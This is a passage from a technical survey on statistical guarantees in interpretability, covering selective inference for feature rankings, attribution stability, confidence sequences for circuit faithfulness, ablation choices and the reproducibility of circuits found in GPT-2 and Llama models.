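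People usually care more about which feature ranks first than about its exact score. A standard significance test between the top feature and the others is too lenient if it uses the same samples that produced the ranking, because the feature ranked first partly through luck in those samples.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) corrects for this with selective inference, which computes p-values conditional on which feature came first. Suppose the top two scores are 0.45 and 0.40, each with an independent standard error of 0.02. An ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.039. Conditioning excludes the half of the null distribution in which the other feature comes first, so the p-value doubles to 0.077 and the ranking is no longer significant at the 5% level. If all standard errors are equal, the test simply doubles the p-value for the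 comparison with the runner-up, however many features there are. A Bonferroni correction over all pairs would be far stricter.

The noise comes only from the computation, so more sampling can usually settle a close ranking. But a researcher who keeps sampling until the ordinary test succeeds will confirm too many false winners. Goldwasser and Hooker also provide a sequential version of the test, designed for checking results repeatedly as samples accumulate. A simpler option is to pick the winner with one batch of samples and test it with a fresh batch.

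The same problem arises, for example, when a saliency map marks one patch of a brain scan and a doctor wants to know whether that patch is really brighter than its surroundings. Noise alone will make some patches look unusually bright, as it did in the dead salmon's scan, and a network that tends to mark bright patches will find them. There is only one scan, so the doctor cannot choose the patch on one half of the data and test it on the other. A selective test instead compares the patch's brightness with what noise would produce in scans for which the network would have marked the same patch. This is harder to compute than the test for rankings because the choice of patch depends on the whole network. A small p-value is evidence that the scan differs at that spot, but not that the network's diagnosis depended on it.

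### Whether the prediction survives when more is revealed

An explanation is often a short list of features that seem to be enough for the prediction. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a loggerhead sea turtle from which LIME selected some patches. The classifier still predicted "loggerhead" from those patches alone, but it predicted "coral reef" when three more were visible.

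Jin and colleagues measure this fragility with the *stability rate*, the probability that the prediction stays the same when the model is given up to $r$ additional features, drawn at random. To estimate it, the researcher draws $N$ random sets of additional features, runs the model with each, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, $N = 150$ is enough to put the estimate within 10 percentage points of the true rate with 90% confidence, whatever the model, the attribution method or the number of features.

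If 22 randomly sampled additions all leave the prediction unchanged, one can conclude with 90% confidence that at most 10% of additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of "hard" stability, although hard stability strictly means that no addition changes the prediction. In their experiments, the explanation is the top quarter of 196 patches, which leaves 147 hidden. There are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three of those, so random sampling would easily miss a single one that changes the prediction.

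On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP (the standard use of Shapley values for single predictions) gave more stable explanations than the gradient-based methods, and all the methods beat a random choice of patches. On short texts the methods were hard to tell apart. The results for large additions should be read with care because every set of up to $r$ patches is equally likely, and sets of about half the hidden patches are by far the most numerous. At $r = 100$, a typical set therefore adds about 73 patches, and raising $r$ further changes almost nothing.

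Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the stability rate depends on how they hide patches and where they cut off the list. The rate also compares the model's answer after patches are added with its answer for the selected patches alone, not with its answer for the full photograph, so patches that lead the model to answer "coral reef" for a turtle could have a perfect stability rate.

### Regions that preserve the prediction

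Alkhatib and Lowry's method looks for a sufficient region of an image, meaning one from which alone the model predicts the same class as it does from the whole image. The model's prediction on the whole image serves as the calibration label, so no separate labels are needed.

For each calibration image, the method hides pixels whose attribution scores fall below a threshold and finds the highest threshold at which the prediction stays the same. It then picks a common threshold that is at or below this highest threshold for about 95% of the calibration images. On a new image, it displays every pixel that scores above the common threshold. Other versions use superpixels, small groups of similar neighbouring pixels.

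As with prediction sets, the useful information is in the size of the region. In the superpixel version on a dataset of animal photographs, regions based on FastSHAP, a network trained to predict Shapley values, covered 24% of the image on average. Regions based on KernelSHAP covered 94.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. A share with that average can't have a larger standard deviation, so almost every region must have covered either the whole image or none of it.

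In many cases, the prediction survived less than 95% of the time. The lowest rate was 73.2%, for one method on a dataset of flowers. The superpixel versions did better, reaching at least 90% on five of the six datasets. The published rates for the sixth, playing cards, seem to contain a copying error, because four of the five methods repeat FastSHAP's results at four different confidence levels. Random variation in the calibration set cannot explain the gaps. On photographs of dogs and cats, one pixel-based version reached only 78.7% with 3,188 calibration images, even though the standard deviation of coverage for a set that size is about 0.4 percentage points.

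The likely cause is the same instability as in the turtle photograph. Alkhatib and Lowry's theorem ensures that the displayed region *contains* a sufficient set of pixels at least 95% of the time, but the region may also contain other pixels that can change the prediction. A stricter calibration would record, for each image, the highest threshold at or below which the prediction never changes. If a new image's value is at or above the common threshold, the displayed region itself preserves the prediction. The 95% guarantee would then apply to what the user sees, although the regions would be larger.

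Even a valid guarantee of this kind applies to images with most of their pixels blanked out, which were rare in the model's training data. A photograph may also contain several regions that are each sufficient, but the method shows only one.

### Intervals that concern the prediction

Some methods combine attribution with conformal prediction to find which features make a prediction uncertain. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, train a model on each subset of features, build its conformal interval, and divide the width of the interval among the features with Shapley values. If a film's predicted rating has an interval four stars wide without any features and three stars wide with all of them, the scores add up to −1 star. A feature with a score of −0.8 accounts for most of the narrowing. The method doesn't provide error bars for the scores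 themselves.

Calibrated explanations attach an interval to each score. Alkhatib and Lowry credit the method to Löfström and colleagues and note that such methods mostly exist for tabular data. It uses Venn-Abers prediction, which turns a classifier's score into two probabilities. The researcher adds the new review to the calibration set, first as unfavourable and then as favourable, and each time fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. If the review shares a step with ten calibration reviews, seven of them favourable, the two probabilities are 7/11 and 8/11, or 64% and 73%. With 100 reviews on the step, 70 of them favourable, they would be 69.3% and 70.3%. The probability fitted with the correct label is calibrated, but the researcher doesn't know which one that is.

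A feature's score is the change in this calibrated probability when the feature changes. If deleting "superb" moves the review to a step where five of ten calibration reviews are favourable, the probabilities fall to 45% and 55%, and the effect of the word lies between 9 and 27 points. This range is wide because little is known about real reviews with similar scores, even though the deletion's effect on the model's own output is known exactly. The guarantee doesn't cover the edited review, because that review doesn't come from the population that supplied the calibration set.

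### When exact attributions mislead

The sampling error of a Shapley value disappears with unlimited computing time. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that even exact scores can fail to show how the output would change if a feature changed a little, which people often use them to estimate.

In a simple case, two models each take one feature, which has a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Both models output 0.3 at the baseline and 0.8 at 1. The first model's output rises steadily and keeps rising beyond 1. The second model's output climbs to 1.0 at the halfway point and then falls, passing 0.8 at 1. The feature gets a score of +0.5 in both models, but increasing it slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

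The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for an input $x$ add up to the difference from the average output on a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

An attribution method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP satisfies both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

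Under these conditions, pick any two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling. For any attribution value, the class contains a model of each kind that receives exactly that value. A test that looks only at the attribution therefore cannot separate them, and its worst-case performance satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

which a coin flip also achieves. Sensitivity is the share of falling models that the test detects, and specificity is the share of rising models that it correctly leaves alone, each for the least favourable model.

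This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived models. They prove that, for a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at the input more than a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and checked the scores against the measured effect of changing one feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so the tests don't show how well scores for larger regions would do.

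The theorem doesn't apply to several uses of attribution scores. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient is right by definition, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail because they depend on the distant baseline. (A later section covers gradient approximations of patching, which concern larger changes.) The theorem also doesn't affect someone who uses scores only to choose which features to test.

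The most general escape is to change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries $n$ random changes of size up to $\delta$ and reports an effect if the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

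With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the model are enough to detect an effect of one feature with 92% probability. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, it is roughly 20,000.

### What a tight interval licenses

If the interval for "superb" runs from 0.449 to 0.451, a researcher can say that another run of the same method would give almost the same score, and can rank "superb" above a word that scores 0.40. The researcher can also say that, with the chosen way of hiding words, revealing "superb" raises this model's output by 0.45 on average across random orders of revealing the words.

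Attribution scores can change with the method used to hide features. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* describes two common methods. One replaces hidden features with baseline values, and the other draws them from their distribution given the visible features. Suppose two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the second one. The baseline for each is its average, 0.5. For an input where both features are 1, the first method gives them scores of 0 and 0.5. The second gives each of them 0.25, because seeing either feature reveals the other. Both sets of scores are exact, so their error bars have zero width even though the scores differ.

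Bordt and colleagues contrast this with the theory of computation, where several independent definitions of "computable" turned out to be equivalent. That agreement is a reason to think the definitions capture the everyday idea, but definitions of "importance" don't agree in this way. A narrow interval also doesn't show that the score reflects anything the network learned, since some saliency maps look much the same when the weights are random.

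One more run of the model, with "superb" deleted, shows that its output for this review falls from 0.8 to 0.3. That drop of 0.5 is well outside the interval, so the interval doesn't even cover the effect of deleting the word.

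## Error bars for patching effects and circuit faithfulness

Deleting a word such as "superb" from a prompt and rerunning the model measures the effect of the deletion directly, without an attribution method. Activation patching does the same for internal components, which makes it the most favourable case for statistical guarantees in interpretability. A researcher studying GPT-2 small can generate any number of prompts from known templates, choose each intervention at random by a stated rule, and compute the score from the model's output without human labels. The researcher can therefore make the draws independent, and a recovery score clipped to between 0 and 1 always has a well-defined mean.

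### From a score to a claim about a population

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) method builds on these advantages. A researcher using it first declares the distributions of inputs and interventions, which fixes the estimand $\theta = \mathbb{E}[Y(X,I)]$. CIF then puts an interval around $\theta$.

The score $Y$ depends on the claim. If the claim is that certain heads support a behaviour, $Y$ is the clipped recovery after restoring those heads. If the claim is that a smaller network reproduces the original, the researcher makes matching changes inside both networks and records $Z = 1$ if their predictions differ and $Z = 0$ otherwise. The smaller network's fidelity is then $F = 1 - \mathbb{E}[Z]$.

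Hoeffding's bound gives a valid interval for either score if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. In practice, people check the results after 100 prompts, check again after 500, and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. The stated coverage of an ordinary interval holds for only one look. If a researcher computes a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points during an experiment, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true mean is about 19%, and it rises with more looks.

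### Confidence sequences and betting

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one after each new score, with

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1-\delta.$$

All the intervals hold together with probability $1-\delta$, so the researcher can check after every prompt and stop at any time.

The simplest way to build one is to divide the permitted failure rate $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes. Asiaee allows a failure rate of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at sample size $n$. These rates add up to $\delta$, and Hoeffding's bound converts each one into a margin of error. For $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 prompts, the margin is 7.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for a researcher who looks at the results only once.

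Betting often gives much narrower intervals. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, start from the observation that if the true mean is $m$, nobody can expect to profit from betting against $m$. For each candidate value $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on every score before seeing it. After $n$ scores, the capital is

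$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big).$$

The bet $\lambda_t$ is positive if the gambler expects a score above $m$ and negative if the gambler expects one below it. A larger bet puts more of the capital at risk. The gambler may use all earlier scores to choose $\lambda_t$, but not $Y_t$ itself.

Suppose $m$ is 0.90 and the bet is 0.5. A score of 1 multiplies the capital by 1.05, and a score of 0.4 multiplies it by 0.75. If the true mean is 0.90, the expected profit on every bet is zero, whatever the strategy. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching 20 would finish with more than the initial 1 unit on average, which cannot happen in a fair game.

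The 95% confidence sequence consists of all values of $m$ for which the capital is still below 20. It excludes the true mean only if the capital from betting against that mean reaches 20, which has probability at most 5% however often the researcher checks. A poor betting strategy makes the interval wider but not invalid. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove that every fair game of this kind against a bounded mean has the form above, so only the choice of bets can be improved.

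### Certified circuits in GPT-2 small

Asiaee applied both kinds of sequence to the recovery scores of circuits for the Mary and John task. The table shows how many samples, up to a limit of 2,000, it took to certify with 95% confidence that average recovery was at least 90% or 95%.

| Circuit | Average recovery | 90%, betting | 90%, Hoeffding | 95%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | not reached | 840 |
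| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | not reached | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

Hoeffding's bound needs 1,875 samples for the 13-head circuit because the margin has to shrink to 7.2 points. A researcher who committed to checking the results only once would have needed about 356. Betting needs far fewer samples because the recoveries vary little. Asiaee limits each bet to 0.5, so if every recovery were exactly 0.972, the capital against 0.90 would grow by at most 3.6% per sample and reach 20 after 87 samples.

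The 3-head circuit passes the 90% test almost as quickly as the 13-head one. It contains only name-mover heads, whose clean activations already contain the results of the earlier steps, so restoring them supplies the answer without the corrupted run having to compute it. A circuit certified at 90% recovery can therefore leave out most of the mechanism.

The certificates also apply to circuits chosen beforehand. If a researcher scans all 144 heads and certifies the best one, a Bonferroni correction raises the required capital from 20 to 2,880. At the same rate of growth, reaching 2,880 takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

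### How much the intervention distribution matters

Asiaee's other experiment used a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. One reduced version kept only half of the 512 units in the second hidden layer, the 256 whose activations varied most. To compare it with the original, Asiaee took two images, replaced each retained unit's activation on the first image by its activation on the second with probability $p$, and checked whether the two networks still agreed.

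With $p = 0.1$, the reduced network's estimated fidelity was 99.0%. Certifying a fidelity of at least 90% took 64 samples with the betting method and 1,141 with Hoeffding's. Because of the limit on the bets, the betting method took 64 samples even when the full network was compared with itself. With $p = 0.5$, the same reduced network had a fidelity of 68.9%. This was the highest of the 12 reduced networks in the comparison, and none of them could be certified at 90%.

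Both estimates are correct for their own population of interventions. The choice of score also matters at $p = 0.5$. In one comparison, Asiaee estimated fidelity at 67.4% by counting disagreements and at 57.8% by using a clipped measure of the distance between the networks' output probabilities, and the confidence sequences did not overlap. At $p = 0.2$ or below, the choice of score made no detectable difference.

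### Looking for failures without changing the target

After seeing a few failures, a researcher may want to test more interventions like them. The plain average would then describe the failure-heavy sample rather than the declared population. CIF corrects for this with *importance weights*. At each step, the researcher draws from the declared distribution $\Pi$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and from a distribution $\tilde q_t$ aimed at failures with probability $\alpha$. The score then gets the weight

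$$w_t = \frac{\Pi(I_t)}{(1-\alpha)\,\Pi(I_t) + \alpha\,\tilde q_t(I_t)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose 5% of interventions are difficult, with a recovery of 0.2, and the rest have a recovery of 1, so the true average is 0.96. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the extra draws are all difficult interventions, these make up 33.5% of the sample, and the unweighted average falls to about 0.73. Weighting each difficult case by about 0.15 and each easy one by about 1.43 brings the expected average back to 0.96. Because the weights have an upper limit, the researcher can divide the weighted scores by that limit and use the same betting method.

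In Asiaee's comparison, sampling guided by past failures did not reduce the number of samples needed. Showing that a poor reduced network had a fidelity below 70% took a median of 88 samples with ordinary sampling and 118 with guided sampling. Certifying a good network at 90% took medians of 1,217 and 3,800. With only five random seeds per method, the first difference could easily be chance. Guided sampling may still be useful for collecting counterexamples rather than estimating an average.

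Asiaee checked the coverage of the sequences in 500 simulated experiments per setting. In the harshest test, the researcher checks the interval after every ten samples and stops as soon as it excludes a value chosen in advance. The lowest coverage was 93.0%, which the appendix shows was for the 90% intervals. The 95% intervals covered the true value in 96.6% of experiments and the 99% intervals in 99.2%. Hoeffding's sequences covered it every time, which shows that they are wider than necessary. All these simulations used one reduced MNIST network.

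### Tests of the circuit hypothesis

High recovery does not show that a model depends on a circuit, or that every part of the circuit is useful. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces statistical tests for both properties. The tests disable an edge, which is a connection between two components, by feeding the receiving component an activation from a corrupted prompt.

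Their preservation test compares the circuit with the full model on random inputs. If the circuit preserves the mechanism, each should score higher than the other about half the time, give or take 10 percentage points. The localisation test disables the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are statistically independent of the full model's. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of that path's edges, and records how much the score changes. Repeating this shows how much the score changes when a useless edge is removed, and an edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that.

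| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into networks by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than (completing a range of years) | fail | fail | fail |

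Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without much loss of faithfulness. Even the two circuits that failed every test in the table were significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the full model's edges, meaning that they beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits in each comparison.

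The preservation test counts only which score is higher, so a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the other half would pass. A pass in the first two columns means only that the data did not reveal a departure from the ideal. With few inputs, even a bad circuit can pass, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens.

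He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, reverse the burden of proof. Their procedure asserts a claim about a circuit only when the data rule out every mechanism that would make it false, with an error rate of at most $\alpha$. A typical claim is that some set of at most three heads carries the answer, in the sense that replacing their activations by those from another prompt changes the model's answer accordingly in more than a stated share of cases. They prove that a procedure certain to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

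$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions, where $D^*$ measures how much information one intervention gives, on average, against the closest mechanism that would falsify the claim.

For a fixed set of heads and a threshold of 90%, $D^*$ is easy to compute. At 95% confidence, the minimum is about 82 interventions if the true success rate is 97%, about 1,260 if it is 92%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed, so a true claim can take too many to certify if the success rate barely exceeds the threshold.

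He and colleagues tested the theory on seven instruction-tuned language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They recorded each claim and its predicted cost before running the interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and the cost fell within the predicted range in 89% of cases. These certificates address the objection that a claim may pass only because there is too little data, but they still depend on the chosen intervention and threshold.

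### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the faithfulness of their indirect-object circuit came from replacing the outputs of other heads with averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes to the method:

- Disabling individual edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when they also respected the token positions in the circuit's description, although this version matches the original hypothesis best.
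- Replacing activations with those from a single corrupted prompt, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores.
- Disabling heads at every token position, instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit, also gave lower scores.
- Computing the averages from more prompts raised the score.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The ratio of the averages is 4.5/5, or 90%. The average of the two ratios, 75% and 150%, is 112.5%. If the researcher clips the ratios at 100% before averaging, as CIF does with recovery scores, the result is 87.5%. With enough prompts, each method gives a narrow, valid interval for its own quantity, and the intervals may not overlap.

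Scores also varied widely between prompts. On the indirect-object task, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show this variation, because it narrows as prompts are added while the spread between prompts stays the same. Researchers should report the spread too.

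Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes all the information it contributes, including that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with its average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the information about which name is right. Ablating with zeros therefore tests a circuit for producing a name at all, while ablating with the average tests a circuit for choosing between names. Both are valid, but a score is incomplete without its ablation method. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared used exactly the same method.

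*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found an especially large effect of this kind. Many studies describe a circuit as a set of edges but test it by keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This can keep many edges that are not in the circuit. Across 75 circuits extracted from five Pythia models, this method raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

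*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to evaluate circuits without depending on one replacement value. A circuit is "patching-robust" if it stays within a stated tolerance of the full model for every replacement activation that inputs from a continuous region could produce. A verification program proves this mathematically, so the result has no sampling error over the patched values. The guarantee covers only a listed set of reference inputs, and the researcher must still choose the region and the tolerance.

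### Effects that depend on other components

Researchers can patch in two directions, by restoring a component to its clean activation during a corrupted run or by corrupting it during a clean run. The gain from the first need not equal the loss from the second.

Restoring a head in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run can have effects of different sizes. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one recovers the whole answer, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one recovers nothing, but corrupting one destroys the answer.

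Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the general relation. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output score with the component and the rest of the network both clean, $Y_{10}$ the score with only the component clean, $Y_{01}$ the score with only the rest clean, and $Y_{00}$ the score with both corrupted. Then

$$\underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{01}}_{\text{loss from corrupting}} = \underbrace{Y_{10} - Y_{00}}_{\text{gain from restoring}} + \underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

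The interaction is zero if the effects of the component and of the rest are additive. In transformers they often aren't, because later layers process both together nonlinearly.

Restoring one name-mover head in a corrupted run of GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, the most of any head. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. Corrupting heads one at a time would rank this head 12th. The averages come from 1,000 pairs of prompts, and more pairs would not remove the difference between the two measurements.

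The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring any of them alone did almost nothing, although corrupting them caused clear damage. This probably also explains why Asiaee's 3-head circuit recovered nearly as much as the 13-head one. CIF's recovery score comes from restoring heads, so heads that matter only in combination with others can add little to it.

The two directions give similar results when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar. On a grammar task where the prompts differ in one singular or plural word, the rank correlation between the two directions' effects across heads was 0.996, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. On the indirect-object task with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

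Groups of heads can interact as well. Corrupting the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 ± 0.14 (95% margin), but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68 ± 0.15. The intervals are far apart, so noise doesn't explain the gap. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted. The effect of these 118 heads therefore has no single value for an interval to contain. Shi and colleagues had seen the same thing with edges, where disabling the whole model did less harm than disabling the circuit.

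Measuring each component in both directions takes only one extra run per prompt and component. A large gap between the two measurements indicates that the component's effect depends on other components. Identifying which ones requires patching pairs and larger groups, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of components.

### Perturbations of the same size

Kousar and Zia call their shuffled pushes in MambaVision *size-matched nulls*. The difference between the damage from real pushes and the damage from shuffled ones is again the mean of a bounded score, so the methods in this section apply to it.

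The null adds randomness because every shuffle is different. With one shuffle per block, removing each of three blocks in the largest MambaVision model seemed to do 0.12 to 0.14 percentage points more damage than the null. Averaged over ten shuffles, the differences fell to between 0.00 and 0.09 points. In Swin-T, an attention-only image classifier, one block's difference fell from 1.65 to 0.32 points. Since each shuffle was tested on 50,000 images, an interval that accounted only for the choice of images would have been narrow but centered on the wrong value. The declared intervention distribution should include the shuffles, and researchers need to sample enough of them.

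A difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that real and shuffled damage are equal. Kousar and Zia therefore used an *equivalence test*, which a model passes only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within a margin fixed before the main runs, here ±0.10 points. All three MambaVision models passed. But removing a block from the largest model causes only 0.11 points of damage on average, so a difference within the margin could be nearly as large as the damage itself.

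They also measured the difference relative to the damage, on a scale where 0 means that shuffled pushes reproduce the damage of every block and 1 means that the differences are as large as the damage. The smallest MambaVision model scored 0.20, Swin-T 0.24 and DeiT-Small 0.91. Relative to the damage, the effects of MambaVision's blocks are therefore about as specific as those of Swin-T's, but removing one of MambaVision's blocks does very little damage of any kind.

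A push of equal size can also be a biased comparison. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffled pushes lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small, which may disturb the network more than the ablation does. Kousar and Zia also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen entries, which keeps every entry's size the same, and got similar results for the smallest MambaVision model.

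Okamoto and Sarti compared a patching effect with the effect of random vectors of the same length. They took the difference between Llama 3.3 70B's activations in dialogues with a more expert partner and with a less expert one, and added it to the model's activations. They then measured how far the output of a probe at the last layer moved towards the other level of expertise. The effect was 0.01 of the full difference when they patched layer 8 and more than 0.90 from layer 40 onwards. The random vectors produced no comparable rise.

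The choice of outcome probably explains much of the contrast with MambaVision. Almost any disturbance can lower a classifier's accuracy, but a random vector is unlikely to push a probe towards a particular level of expertise. Size-matched nulls are therefore most needed when researchers measure a component's importance by general damage, as in most ablation studies.

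## Whether the same circuit would be found again

The intervals in the previous section apply to a circuit that a researcher has already chosen. Another researcher studying the same model and task with different prompts might have chosen a different circuit. Putting an error bar on that choice is harder, because the choice is a set of components rather than a single score.

### Why a circuit has no simple margin of error

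Most automated methods score every edge on each prompt, average the scores over a dataset, and keep the edges whose averages are high enough. Suppose a researcher keeps edges with an average above 0.30. Edge A has a true average of 0.31 and edge B one of 0.29, and both estimates have a standard error of 0.02. If the estimates follow bell curves, fewer than half of all datasets will put A in the circuit and leave B out. The estimates are rarely off by more than 0.04, but an error that small can add either edge to the circuit or remove it.

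The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that occur in at least one of them:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

If two 10-edge circuits share eight edges, their union has 12 edges and the Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67, which is lower than the 0.8 share of edges they have in common. Differences in size also lower the index, so a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 20-edge one has an index of 0.5.

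Chance agreement depends on how much of the network the circuits include. Two random sets of 28 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small would have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.0004, but two random halves of a network would score about 0.33. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore divides each overlap by the value expected for random sets of the same sizes. Its circuits overlapped by 0.53 to 0.83 across random seeds, depending on the task, or 45 to 243 times the chance value. Between 89% and 95% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one, so much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size.

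### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

Méloux and colleagues traced the instability to the scores. They first measured each edge's effect exactly by patching every edge separately. This takes about two runs of the model per edge and prompt, or 65,000 runs per prompt for GPT-2 small, so they did it only for that model and two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect.

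The gradient-based scores from edge attribution patching were usually smaller than the exact effects but varied more in relative terms, and their standard deviation often exceeded their mean.

These figures are for single prompts, and averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. The gradient method therefore needs four times as many prompts for the same relative precision. More prompts would not correct an approximation that is too low or too high on average.

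### How far the circuits overlap

To find circuits, Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement.

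They created 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The mean overlap between circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges.

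The results behind the averages vary widely. In the table, the circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new data | Overlap, paraphrase | Error, bootstrap | Error, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% | 24% |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% | 18% |
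| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% | 15% |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% | 22% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% | 3% |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested | 80% | 77% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested | 75% | 74% |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested | 8% | 6% |

Analysis settings can matter more than the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on Llama Instruct for the Greater-Than task and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. Changing both how the method averages scores and what it substitutes for a deleted signal reduced the overlap to 0.086. The two circuits have 10 and 28 edges, so they share three edges. They are about equally faithful, with errors of 20% and 19%.

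Varying many settings at once for GPT-2 small on the same task produced 330 circuits. Of the 464 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only a few appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

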